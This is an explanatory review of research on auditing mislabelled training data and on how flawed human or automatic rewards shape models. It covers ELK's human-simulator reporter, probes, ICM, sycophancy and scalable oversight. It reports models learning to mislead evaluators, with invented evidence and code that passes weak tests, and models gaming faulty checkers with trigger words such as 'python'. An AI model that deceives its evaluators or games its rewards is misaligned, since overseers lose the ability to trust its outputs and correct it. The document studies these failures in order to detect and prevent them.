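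The audit also missed a subtler bias. In microscope images of cells, the researchers gave one group of images looser outlines, about 4% larger than the careful ones. As the share of loose outlines in that group rose from 0% to 100%, the audit's reading barely changed, from 10.1% to 9.9%.

A high reading can also be misleading. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, the audit gave 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers changed anything. The annotators may have outlined lesions less accurately on darker skin, or the lesions may have been harder for the model to detect. Parikh and colleagues treat such readings as a reason to have experts examine the images.

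## Does a model trained on wrong labels still represent the right answers?

A model that has learned a labelling error predicts the wrong labels, but earlier steps of its computation may still contain information that contradicts them. Burns and colleagues found some of this information by training probes on their student models' activations, but they needed reference labels to do it. An auditor who doubts the reference labels needs another way to find this information, and some reason to believe that it reflects the truth rather than the labellers' opinion.

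### Two reporters that fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem using an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, which is too complicated for people to follow. The system's predictor takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People then judge whether the predicted video looks good. Some plans look good because the diamond is safe, and others because someone has tampered with the camera or left a fake diamond on the pedestal. To predict the video accurately when there is tampering, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form, even though the video doesn't show it.

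The researchers want to extract that information by adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer, and this training could produce either of two very different reporters.

A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that.

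| What happens | Human label for "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | yes (wrong) | no | yes |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two, both reporters fit every label, so the labels give no reason to prefer either. If the data also include some cases like the third, the human simulator fits the labels better. With X-rays, the direct translator would report whether the bone is broken, while the human simulator would report what the hospital's readers would write, so the simulator would fit the labels better on every faint fracture in the training data. Random labelling errors do not favour the simulator, because neither reporter can predict them.

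A rough calculation shows how few mistakes it takes. Suppose that training favours simpler functions, measured in bits of program length, and that the direct translator is the simpler of the two. Among 10,000 labels, ten are wrong in a way that the human simulator predicts. The translator can't tell which ten, so the best it can do is give each of its answers a probability of 99.9%. Fitting the labels then costs it

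10 × log₂(1,000) + 9,990 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 114 bits

while the simulator, which predicts every label with certainty, pays nothing. The translator wins only if its program is at least 114 bits shorter, which is about the length of 14 typed characters. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, it would have to be 1,140 bits shorter. More labels of the same quality therefore make the human simulator more likely.

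The direct translator may not even be simpler than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor in their example represents every cell, while people recognise only larger objects and know roughly how they move. A direct translator has to contain the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, but a human simulator needs only people's rules of thumb about objects. As the objects get larger, the patterns grow faster than the rules, so the simulator can be the shorter program. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about preferences involves the same difficulty, because simplicity can favour the wrong explanation there too.

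A human simulator might still be detectable from unlikely combinations of answers. Suppose an action leads to a faked video 49% of the time and really stops the thief 1% of the time. People notice the action but don't understand it, and they think tampering and a real rescue are equally unlikely. The diamond will look safe about half the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a rescue in 1%, with no correlation between the two. The simulator reports each in about 25% of cases but almost never both, whereas two independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. Training could penalise this pattern, but Christiano and colleagues also outline how a dishonest reporter could adjust its answers to hide it.

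"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" nevertheless treats mistaken labels as the more manageable part of the problem, since training could produce a human simulator even if every label were correct. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects the errors themselves to be the main obstacle for very capable systems.) One remedy it proposes is to penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. Another is to look for labels that have an unusually strong influence on the reporter's answers in situations where the two reporters would disagree, and then recheck or discard those labels. That would be a label audit, but the auditor would first have to find such situations.

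### Language models that answer wrongly for "Bob"

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models to compare what a network represents with what it answers. They finetuned eight open language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions. Each prompt named either Alice or Bob. The training label was correct if the prompt named Alice, and followed a rule that is often wrong if it named Bob.

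Bob's rules produce systematic errors that imitate plausible mistakes, and a model can learn them exactly. On addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he judges "34 + 25 = 69" true and "34 + 25 = 59" false. He calls a city a regional capital if it is the region's largest city. He judges whether a film or product review is positive by looking for words from a list of positive ones.

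The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations from Alice's prompts, using her correct labels, and applied the probes to Bob's prompts. Each probe used one layer's activations to score every statement, and true statements were meant to score higher. The most accurate version used activations from two copies of each question, one with the answer "true" added and one with "false".

Mallen and colleagues measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. They used AUROC to calculate a form of performance gap recovered (PGR). The lower end of the PGR scale is the score of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the upper end is the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The table gives the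 averages.

| Probe | Alice's questions to Bob's | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on paired answers | 89% | 75% |
| Logistic regression on the question alone | 81% | 68% |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS), trained without labels | 66% | 54% |

The right-hand column is the more realistic test, because people can usually supply trusted labels only for easy questions. "Easy" means the easiest quarter of each dataset, and "hard" means the hardest quarter. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, between a lower end of 0.53 and an upper end of 0.87. The share of the gap recovered varied by subject, from 92% on which hemisphere a city is in to 40% on science questions.

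Learning Bob's errors removed almost none of the model's information about the correct answers. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's. Finding this information is harder without correct labels for Bob's prompts. The model's output matches the correct answer in Alice's prompts, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either. When the name changed to Bob, probes on middle layers usually predicted the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines the same ambiguity in a model trained with rewards, and argues that a probe fitted only where the model answers truthfully can't distinguish the correct answer from the model's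 upcoming output.

#### Detecting a change in how the model answers

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without having any examples of them. For each of Alice's easy questions, they listed the scores from the probes on every layer, and they fitted a normal distribution to these lists. They then measured how unusual each new question's list x was by its Mahalanobis distance,

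√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the average list and Σ describes how the scores normally vary together. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95 for the best probes.

The detectors may have responded to the name Bob as well as to the untruthful answers. The best detectors still scored 0.75 to 0.90 on three datasets where the models behaved much the same for both names. But they were nearly perfect on most of the others, so the name alone doesn't explain the result. Using the method for a label audit also requires a set of examples on which the model is known to answer truthfully. The method won't flag faint fractures if the network processes them exactly as it processes healthy bones.

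#### These models had also seen the right answers

The "Bob" experiments are less encouraging about a dataset in which everyone makes the same mistake. During finetuning, each model saw correct labels for the same kind of question whenever the prompt named Alice. The model had to represent the right answer to predict her labels, and her name indicated when to use it. In a set of X-rays where every faint fracture is labeled "no fracture", no reader provides the correct labels. A network trained only on those images gets no training signal to represent the difference between faint fractures and healthy bones, because both have the same label.

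Pretraining can supply some of what is missing, and in the experiments PGR was higher for more capable base models. The finetuning method also mattered. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed. When they trained all the weights instead, the best probe's PGR on hard questions fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model. A PGR of 69% is still good, but the drop suggests that heavier training on wrong labels could make the right answers harder for a probe to recover.

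The experiments more closely match data of mixed quality. Mallen and colleagues give the example of a model finetuned on code, some of which contains security flaws. The model may learn to write insecure code when a prompt resembles the poor examples. Someone could train a probe on code that experts have checked, then use it to look for flaws in the rest. They would have to know which examples are trustworthy, as with the men's masks in the face experiments by Parikh and colleagues.

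*On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) reports that networks trained on corrupted labels often do poorly on correctly labeled test data, yet a probe on their middle layers recovers a surprising amount of accuracy. However, the paper attributes the poor performance to memorisation, which auditors can already avoid by using held-out predictions.

### Searching for labels without supervision

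An auditor could also set the suspect labels aside and have a pretrained model relabel the examples. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that fit together well according to the model, without using any human labels.

The score for a set of labels D has two parts:

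U(D) = α · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − I(D)

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high if the model can confidently infer each label yᵢ from its example xᵢ and the other labeled examples. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both labeled correct. The weight α balances the two. Without the penalty for contradictions, a set in which every label is "true" could score well, because each label would be easy to predict from the others.

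Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposite claims. The first pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the second is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Only one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. One set labels honesty and cheating as more harmless, and another labels lying and correct code as more harmless. These two sets don't reflect a single idea, so they are hard to predict. The other two are the sensible set and its exact opposite. Both are consistent, and the sensible one scores higher only because the model has already learned what "harmless" means.

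Checking every possible set would take too long, so the method builds one up step by step:

1. It starts with a few examples, typically eight, and labels them at random.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labeled, and gives it the label that the model considers most likely given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the best.
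4. If the total score has risen, it accepts the change. If the score has fallen by some amount d, it accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T).

T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. The search therefore accepts a change that lowers the score by 1 about 90% of the time at first and less often later, which lets it escape from a bad start. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

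They then finetuned models on the resulting labels and compared them with the same models trained on other labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | ICM labels | Benchmark's own labels | Crowdworkers' labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to math problems | 77.0 | 78.1 | | 75.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | | 81.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | | 65.5 | 65.2 |
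| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | | 77.0 |

On the first three tasks, ICM also did much better than CCS, which scored 67%, 63% and 53%. CCS searches for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite, confident scores, and many features other than truth can meet that condition.

The gender task is the best evidence that a model can outdo its human judges in this way. Five people who tried it answered correctly about 60% of the time, while the reference labels came from the bloggers' own descriptions of themselves and so didn't depend on those judges. The result for chatbot replies is harder to interpret because the researchers scored each model against the majority view of four human raters. That comparison can reveal one rater's mistakes, but not a preference for wrong answers that most raters share. In a larger test, the researchers trained a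 Claude 4 Sonnet assistant with ICM labels and got results about as good on average as with human labels. This test has a similar limit, because they scored the assistants with another reward model.

ICM also failed in a case designed to defeat it. The researchers made pairs of poems in which the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. This was expected, since the model couldn't have known about the preference, but it shows that the method finds concepts the model already treats as natural for the question.

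A systematic error can be one of those concepts. The rule that every yellow tomato is unripe is as consistent and predictable as the truth, so coherence alone can't rule it out. The choice between them depends on what the model learned in pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that a family of methods that includes ICM succeeds when the pretrained model's predictions closely approximate the process that generates the data. An auditor who compares ICM's labels with a hospital's could therefore find errors specific to that hospital, but would probably miss a misconception that is also common in the model's training text.

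A control experiment also supports this. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with these labels did substantially worse than models prompted with ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, the remaining mistakes fit that understanding too, and running the same search again is unlikely to expose them.

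### When truth is not the easiest thing to find

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. In them, truth is often the most noticeable difference between examples, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has a clear answer. The researchers built datasets that lack one or another of these features, and no method they tested did reliably well on them. They tested CCS and other probes, several ways of prompting, and probes trained on an easy labeled task. In place of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and has similar accuracy, which repeatedly labels the data using its own earlier labels as examples.

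In the simplest test by Canavan and colleagues, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem, and the prompt added a distraction by mentioning that a professor favored one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion does more harm because the model represents it more prominently. This is a bad sign for audits of human-labeled data, where the feature most likely to compete with the truth is what people believe. The student models trained by Burns and colleagues had a similar shortcut when the prompt included the weak label.

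The researchers could ask about two real features of the political statements, their political leaning and their factual accuracy. When they asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers followed political leaning, as intended. When they asked whether it was factually correct, the answers still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy for every method except certain combinations of many probes. An auditor using one of the other methods would have got a list of suspected errors that largely reflected political leaning.

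The tests with unequal numbers of true and false examples are especially relevant to label audits, because most labels in a typical dataset are right. In one test, the methods had to recognise malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. No method that used this data exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on a separate task of comparing numbers, which the imbalance couldn't affect, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Imbalance didn't always hurt. On math problems, CCS did about as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every one was right.

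The last test mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the math and middling scores to the opinions. To measure this, the researchers calculated

relative confidence = ½ · Var(math scores) / Var(all scores, with both kinds weighted equally)

which is 50% if the two kinds of score have the same distribution and approaches 100% if the opinions all score near the middle. Some methods ranked the math solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of them reached a relative confidence of 60%. In an audit, such a method might flag an ambiguous X-ray as confidently as a clear mistake.

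Combining many probes, or combining unsupervised training with easy labeled examples, sometimes helped but didn't reliably solve any of the problems. Some of the datasets are artificial, and Canavan and colleagues didn't test finetuning, which Wen and colleagues used for their main results. But Canavan and colleagues point out that nobody would notice such failures in the cases where unsupervised methods are most needed, because there are no trusted labels to compare the answers with.

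### What an auditor must know before trusting a probe

A probe trained without labels usually still needs some outside labels. CCS finds a direction in the activations but doesn't determine which end means "true". Mallen and colleagues chose the end using labeled examples, and Canavan and colleagues chose whichever end gave the better score. An auditor also has to choose a layer and a type of probe. Choosing them by agreement with the suspect labels would favour a probe that predicts what the hospital would write over one that identifies every fracture correctly.

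A better test uses cases that have the same recorded label but different true labels. Suppose CT scans have confirmed 20 faint fractures and 20 healthy wrists, all of which the hospital labeled "no fracture". A probe that only predicts the hospital's label should score the two groups about the same, so its AUROC should be about 0.5. A probe that predicts the true label should score the fractures higher. Forty cases are too few to train a good probe, but enough to detect a large difference between existing probes.

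Passing this test would justify using the probe to search for other faint fractures. It wouldn't show that the probe can recognise a growth plate that readers have mistaken for a break, since the model may never have learned the difference. Probes can also fail after smaller changes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a result by Kumar (2026) in which changing only the writing style reduced the accuracy of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance.

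Without any confirmed cases, an auditor can at least train several different reporters and investigate every case where one of them contradicts the labellers. Christiano and colleagues recommend this for the vault, where they would treat a plan as unsafe if any reporter indicates tampering. They reason that a faulty reporter will most likely fail by agreeing with people, so a disagreement is worth investigating even if it comes from only one reporter. But if all the reporters agree with the recorded labels, the auditor has learned little, because all of them may be human simulators. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a different approach and trains a model on descriptions of better and worse evaluators.

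## What happens when flawed judgments are used as rewards?

A model that learns raters' mistakes from labels repeats them on similar cases. Chatbot developers also use the ratings as a reward, so training changes the chatbot's answers in whatever way earns better ratings. The chatbot then gives more of the answers that raters wrongly approve of, including kinds that were rare among the answers they rated.

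### From comparisons to rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers evaluators prefer. It gives each answer y a score r(y), and a standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(evaluators prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If evaluators prefer A to B in 7 of 10 comparisons, the reward model learns to score A ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 higher than B. The comparisons serve as reference labels, so the model also learns the evaluators' consistent mistakes.

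In the next stage, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original chatbot. If training strikes the ideal balance between reward and penalty, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to

p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is its probability before training. A smaller β means harder optimisation.

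A hypothetical chatbot answers each question either correctly, with the necessary caveats, or wrongly but confidently. At first it gives the confident wrong answer 10% of the time on every subject. Evaluators prefer the correct answer in 9 of 10 comparisons, except on tenancy law, where they prefer the confident wrong one in 7 of 10. One question in ten is about tenancy law. With β at 0.25, the odds of a wrong answer on tenancy law rise from 1/9 to (1/9) × (7/3)⁴, or about 3.3 to 1.

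| β | Wrong on other questions | Wrong on tenancy law | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 21% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 38% | 3.9% |
| 0.25 | almost 0% | 77% | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | almost 0% | 99.8% | 10% |

Light training clearly improves the chatbot. Harder training barely improves the other answers but keeps making the tenancy answers worse, until the chatbot is wrong as often as it was at the start. The average reward rises with every row of the table, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the chatbot was steadily improving.

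A model trained to copy the answers that evaluators preferred would be wrong on 70% of the tenancy questions and 10% of the others. Its overall error rate would be higher than in any row of the table, but its error rate on tenancy law would not rise above the evaluators' 70%. Reward training, by contrast, makes a model almost always give the answer that evaluators prefer 7 times in 10, whether that answer is right or wrong.

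Real chatbots can also find answers that no evaluator has compared. Suppose a chatbot never gets a particular question right, and evaluators reject 96 of its first 100 attempts but approve 4 that cite an invented statistic. The evaluators are wrong 4% of the time. Only those four attempts earn a reward, so training makes answers like them more common. If every attempt eventually cites an invented statistic, the evaluators will be wrong every time, even though their judgment hasn't changed.

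### Rewarding agreement with the user

Chatbots often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency called sycophancy, and human preferences are one likely cause. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues used 23 features to describe pairs of replies in an Anthropic dataset, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted which reply people chose in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Other things being equal, people somewhat preferred replies that matched the user's beliefs. They also preferred truthful replies, so these preferences conflict when the user is mistaken.

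*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are more common among the original model's high-reward replies than among its replies in general. The tenancy example meets a similar condition, because confident wrong answers are 10% of the chatbot's answers on that subject but get all the highest scores.

Newer studies suggest that human preferences are only part of the explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the preferred replies in three preference datasets are somewhat more validating on average. However, ties are common, and the largest differences often occur where agreeing with the user is appropriate.

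The cause can also be hard to find in the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models became more sycophantic after training on pairs with no blatant examples of sycophancy. About 6% of the preferred replies agreed with the user, as did about 6% of the rejected replies. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred reply 10.6% of the time. An auditor looking for pairs that rewarded false agreement would have found few, and removing them all probably would not have eliminated the effect.

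Many reward models still favor wrong answers that users suggest. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five of them on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The models stopped preferring the right answer in 25% to 87% of the cases where they had otherwise preferred it on grade-school math, and in 22% to 55% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Removing a direction in the activations that separates agreement from disagreement lowered this rate from 36.5% to 16.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model on one set of questions, but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% for another model on math.

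### Evaluators who accept more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge a model before and after it is trained for human approval. They used one reading task, one programming task, and models with 7 billion parameters.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

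In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Those tests resembled the ones the students wrote.

Approval rose in every case, but the models' answers became barely more accurate.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
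|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With only two answers to choose from, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

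The flawed rewards seem to be responsible. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The students also spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness on their part doesn't explain the result.

After training for approval, the model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. One of them passed 27% of the full set of tests. The program from the model without this training passed 58%, but it failed the student's first test.

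These results make a label audit harder, because the same people will judge the trained model's answers less accurately than before if they are asked to recheck them. A type of probe that almost perfectly detected flaws deliberately planted in another model's programs did little better than guessing on the trained model's programs. However, the evaluators were short of time, and Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more skilled people would resist the effect.

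Similar evidence comes from newer models with AI evaluators. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one study, a weak AI judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. In another study, training against judges that reason before deciding produced answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to check the results.

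### Automatic checkers that make mistakes

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks each answer, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model being trained attempts each problem several times, the checker scores each attempt 1 or 0, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely.

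Checkers make mistakes too. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. If these errors are random, Gupta and Joshi show that

average reward = ρ⁺ + J · r*, with J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the group's average removes ρ⁺, so random errors only multiply the learning signal by J. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a model learns if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and collapses if J is negative.

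A systematic error can do much more damage than a random error at the same rate. Suppose two checkers both accept every right answer and half of the wrong ones, so that J is 0.5. The first chooses which wrong answers to accept at random, so a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.5 on average, and the model still does better by solving the problem. The second accepts any wrong answer that contains "therefore", which half of them happen to contain, so the model can get the full reward by always using the word. Once it does, right and wrong answers get the same reward, and training no longer favors right answers.

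Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on sums with several decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with checkers they had altered in different ways. The table gives each model's accuracy on new sums.

| Checker's error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
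| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |

When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly put it in front of their usual working, and their progress stalled. When it was "python", they began writing code and making up its output, so the reward trained them to stop doing the arithmetic.

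The error rates in this table aren't matched, because a systematic error's rate depends on what the model writes, which changes during training. But Egashira and colleagues also tested errors triggered by short phrases, two of which were about equally common at the start. The phrase "to the result" appeared in 12.1% of OLMo's outputs before training, and rewarding it led to 68% accuracy. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8%, and rewarding it led to 2% accuracy, because the model began repeating the prompt. Before training, outputs containing "to the result" were right more often than average, and those containing "reason step by" were right less often. Both phrases were rarer at the start than the 20% of wrong answers accepted at random, but rewarding them did much more harm.

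In another test, the researchers made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, which halved the accepted range. This lowered the initial error rate but made the results worse. An error also has to be reliable for the model to exploit it. When "python" earned the undeserved reward only half the time, training went almost normally.

Rejecting correct answers usually does less damage than accepting wrong ones. A checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by repeating words. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of error while holding the total amount of reward error constant. Their model ended up more accurate when more of the errors withheld rewards from right answers and fewer rewarded wrong ones.

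In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a math model with answer keys that were entirely wrong. Keys containing the model's own typical mistakes left its accuracy 8 to 10 points lower than correct keys did, while keys containing random numbers left it below its level before training. Random errors therefore did more harm, which seems to contradict this account. But a key of random numbers rejects almost every right answer, so J is close to zero, whereas J was 0.5 or more for the random errors in the table. The model's own mistakes may have done less harm because they at least rewarded well-formed answers.

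Zhu and Kang also found that earlier claims of robustness to wrong keys relied on data in which at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. To test the effect of real human errors, they rechecked 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions with database queries and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5% to 12% less accurate.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows theoretically that some reward errors are harmless and some even help, so a checker's accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how training will go. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion in their survey, although 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

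A collapse is easy to notice. In one study in the survey, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which an AI judge accepted as an answer. A plateau is harder to detect because the answers look normal and the recorded reward is nearly perfect.

An accurate checker can help even if developers use it only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth training step was enough to get past the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using one at every second step. In most cases the models learned to solve the problem but also kept producing the trigger, so the faulty checker's error rate stayed near 100%.

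### Telling the model how reliable its evaluator is

If developers can't replace a flawed evaluator, they may still be able to describe its flaws. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any used in training, hoping the model will adjust its answers to match.

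One experiment tested this with rewards on one-digit addition. A user proposes an answer that is wrong about half the time, and the model says whether it is correct. A number s, between 0.5 and 1.5 during training, sets how strongly the evaluator favors replies that agree with the user.

| | Model replies "correct" | Model replies "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | the larger of 1 and s | 0 |
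| User is wrong | s | 1 |

Since s averages 1, a model that isn't shown s gets the same average reward whether it always agrees or always tells the truth. A model that is shown s does best by telling the truth when s is below 1 and agreeing when s is above 1, a strategy that requires checking the sum. The prompt gives s as a "suggestibility level" of 33% to 100%, and the researchers test the model at 0%.

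False agreement was 47.9% after training without the description and 21.6% with it, while accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Shuffling the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards removed the benefit. But in three of the nine runs, the model kept its habit of agreeing, and results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points for false agreement.

The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already had a false agreement rate of 47.4% before training. This rate and its accuracy, 52.6%, add up to 100%, so false agreement seems to be measured as a share of all problems, not just those where the user was wrong. If so, the untrained model must have accepted nearly every wrong sum. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can reduce existing sycophancy and provides little evidence about sycophancy that flawed rewards create.

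The other experiment used supervised training instead of rewards. The researchers finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political articles written from four slanted perspectives, two progressive and two conservative. In one version, each prompt named the article's perspective. They then asked the model for unbiased writing, a description it had not seen in training. Another AI model judged whether the writing treated opposing sides alike.

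| | Even-handed responses |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 82.0% |
| Trained on slanted articles | 49.8% |
| Trained on slanted articles with descriptions | 64.8% |

The descriptions restored nearly half of the even-handedness that the slanted articles had removed. The untrained model still did best, although it refused more requests. The judge came from the same model family as the writer of the training articles, so Harris and colleagues take the scores to show only the direction of the effect.

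Both experiments are small, with short tasks and a single model each, and the researchers present them as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that developers may describe an evaluator wrongly and that a model might ignore a description of an evaluator it has never encountered. They argue that describing how an evaluator gives feedback is still easier than giving accurate feedback. That is plausible for a known weakness, such as being swayed by agreement, but an error nobody has noticed is harder to describe. A hospital that doesn't know its readers miss faint fractures can't mention this in a description of them.

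## Do critique and debate reveal errors that evaluators share?

A model might be able to show a hospital's readers the faint fractures they miss. This is one aim of scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. In critique, a model describes what is wrong with an answer. In debate, two models argue against each other and a judge decides which is right.

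Critique and debate both give evaluators arguments they might not have thought of. But someone still has to decide which arguments are correct, during and after training. If that person makes the same mistake as everyone else, the method may confirm it. So it matters where each method's standard of correctness comes from.

### Recognising a flaw and stating it

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) measures whether a model states the flaws it can recognise. The model writes several answers to a question. The researchers then select either the answer rated best by a discriminator, a version of the model trained to recognise flawed answers, or the answer that receives the least severe criticism from the model. If the discriminator's choices are right more often than the critique-based choices, the model recognises some flaws that it doesn't state.

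On three of the paper's tasks, however, including addition and alphabetizing words, choosing by critiques worked better than choosing by the discriminator. The paper's explanation is that a person checked whether each critique was valid, while the discriminator relied only on what it had learned from its labels. At least part of the critiques' advantage therefore came from an outside check on correctness.

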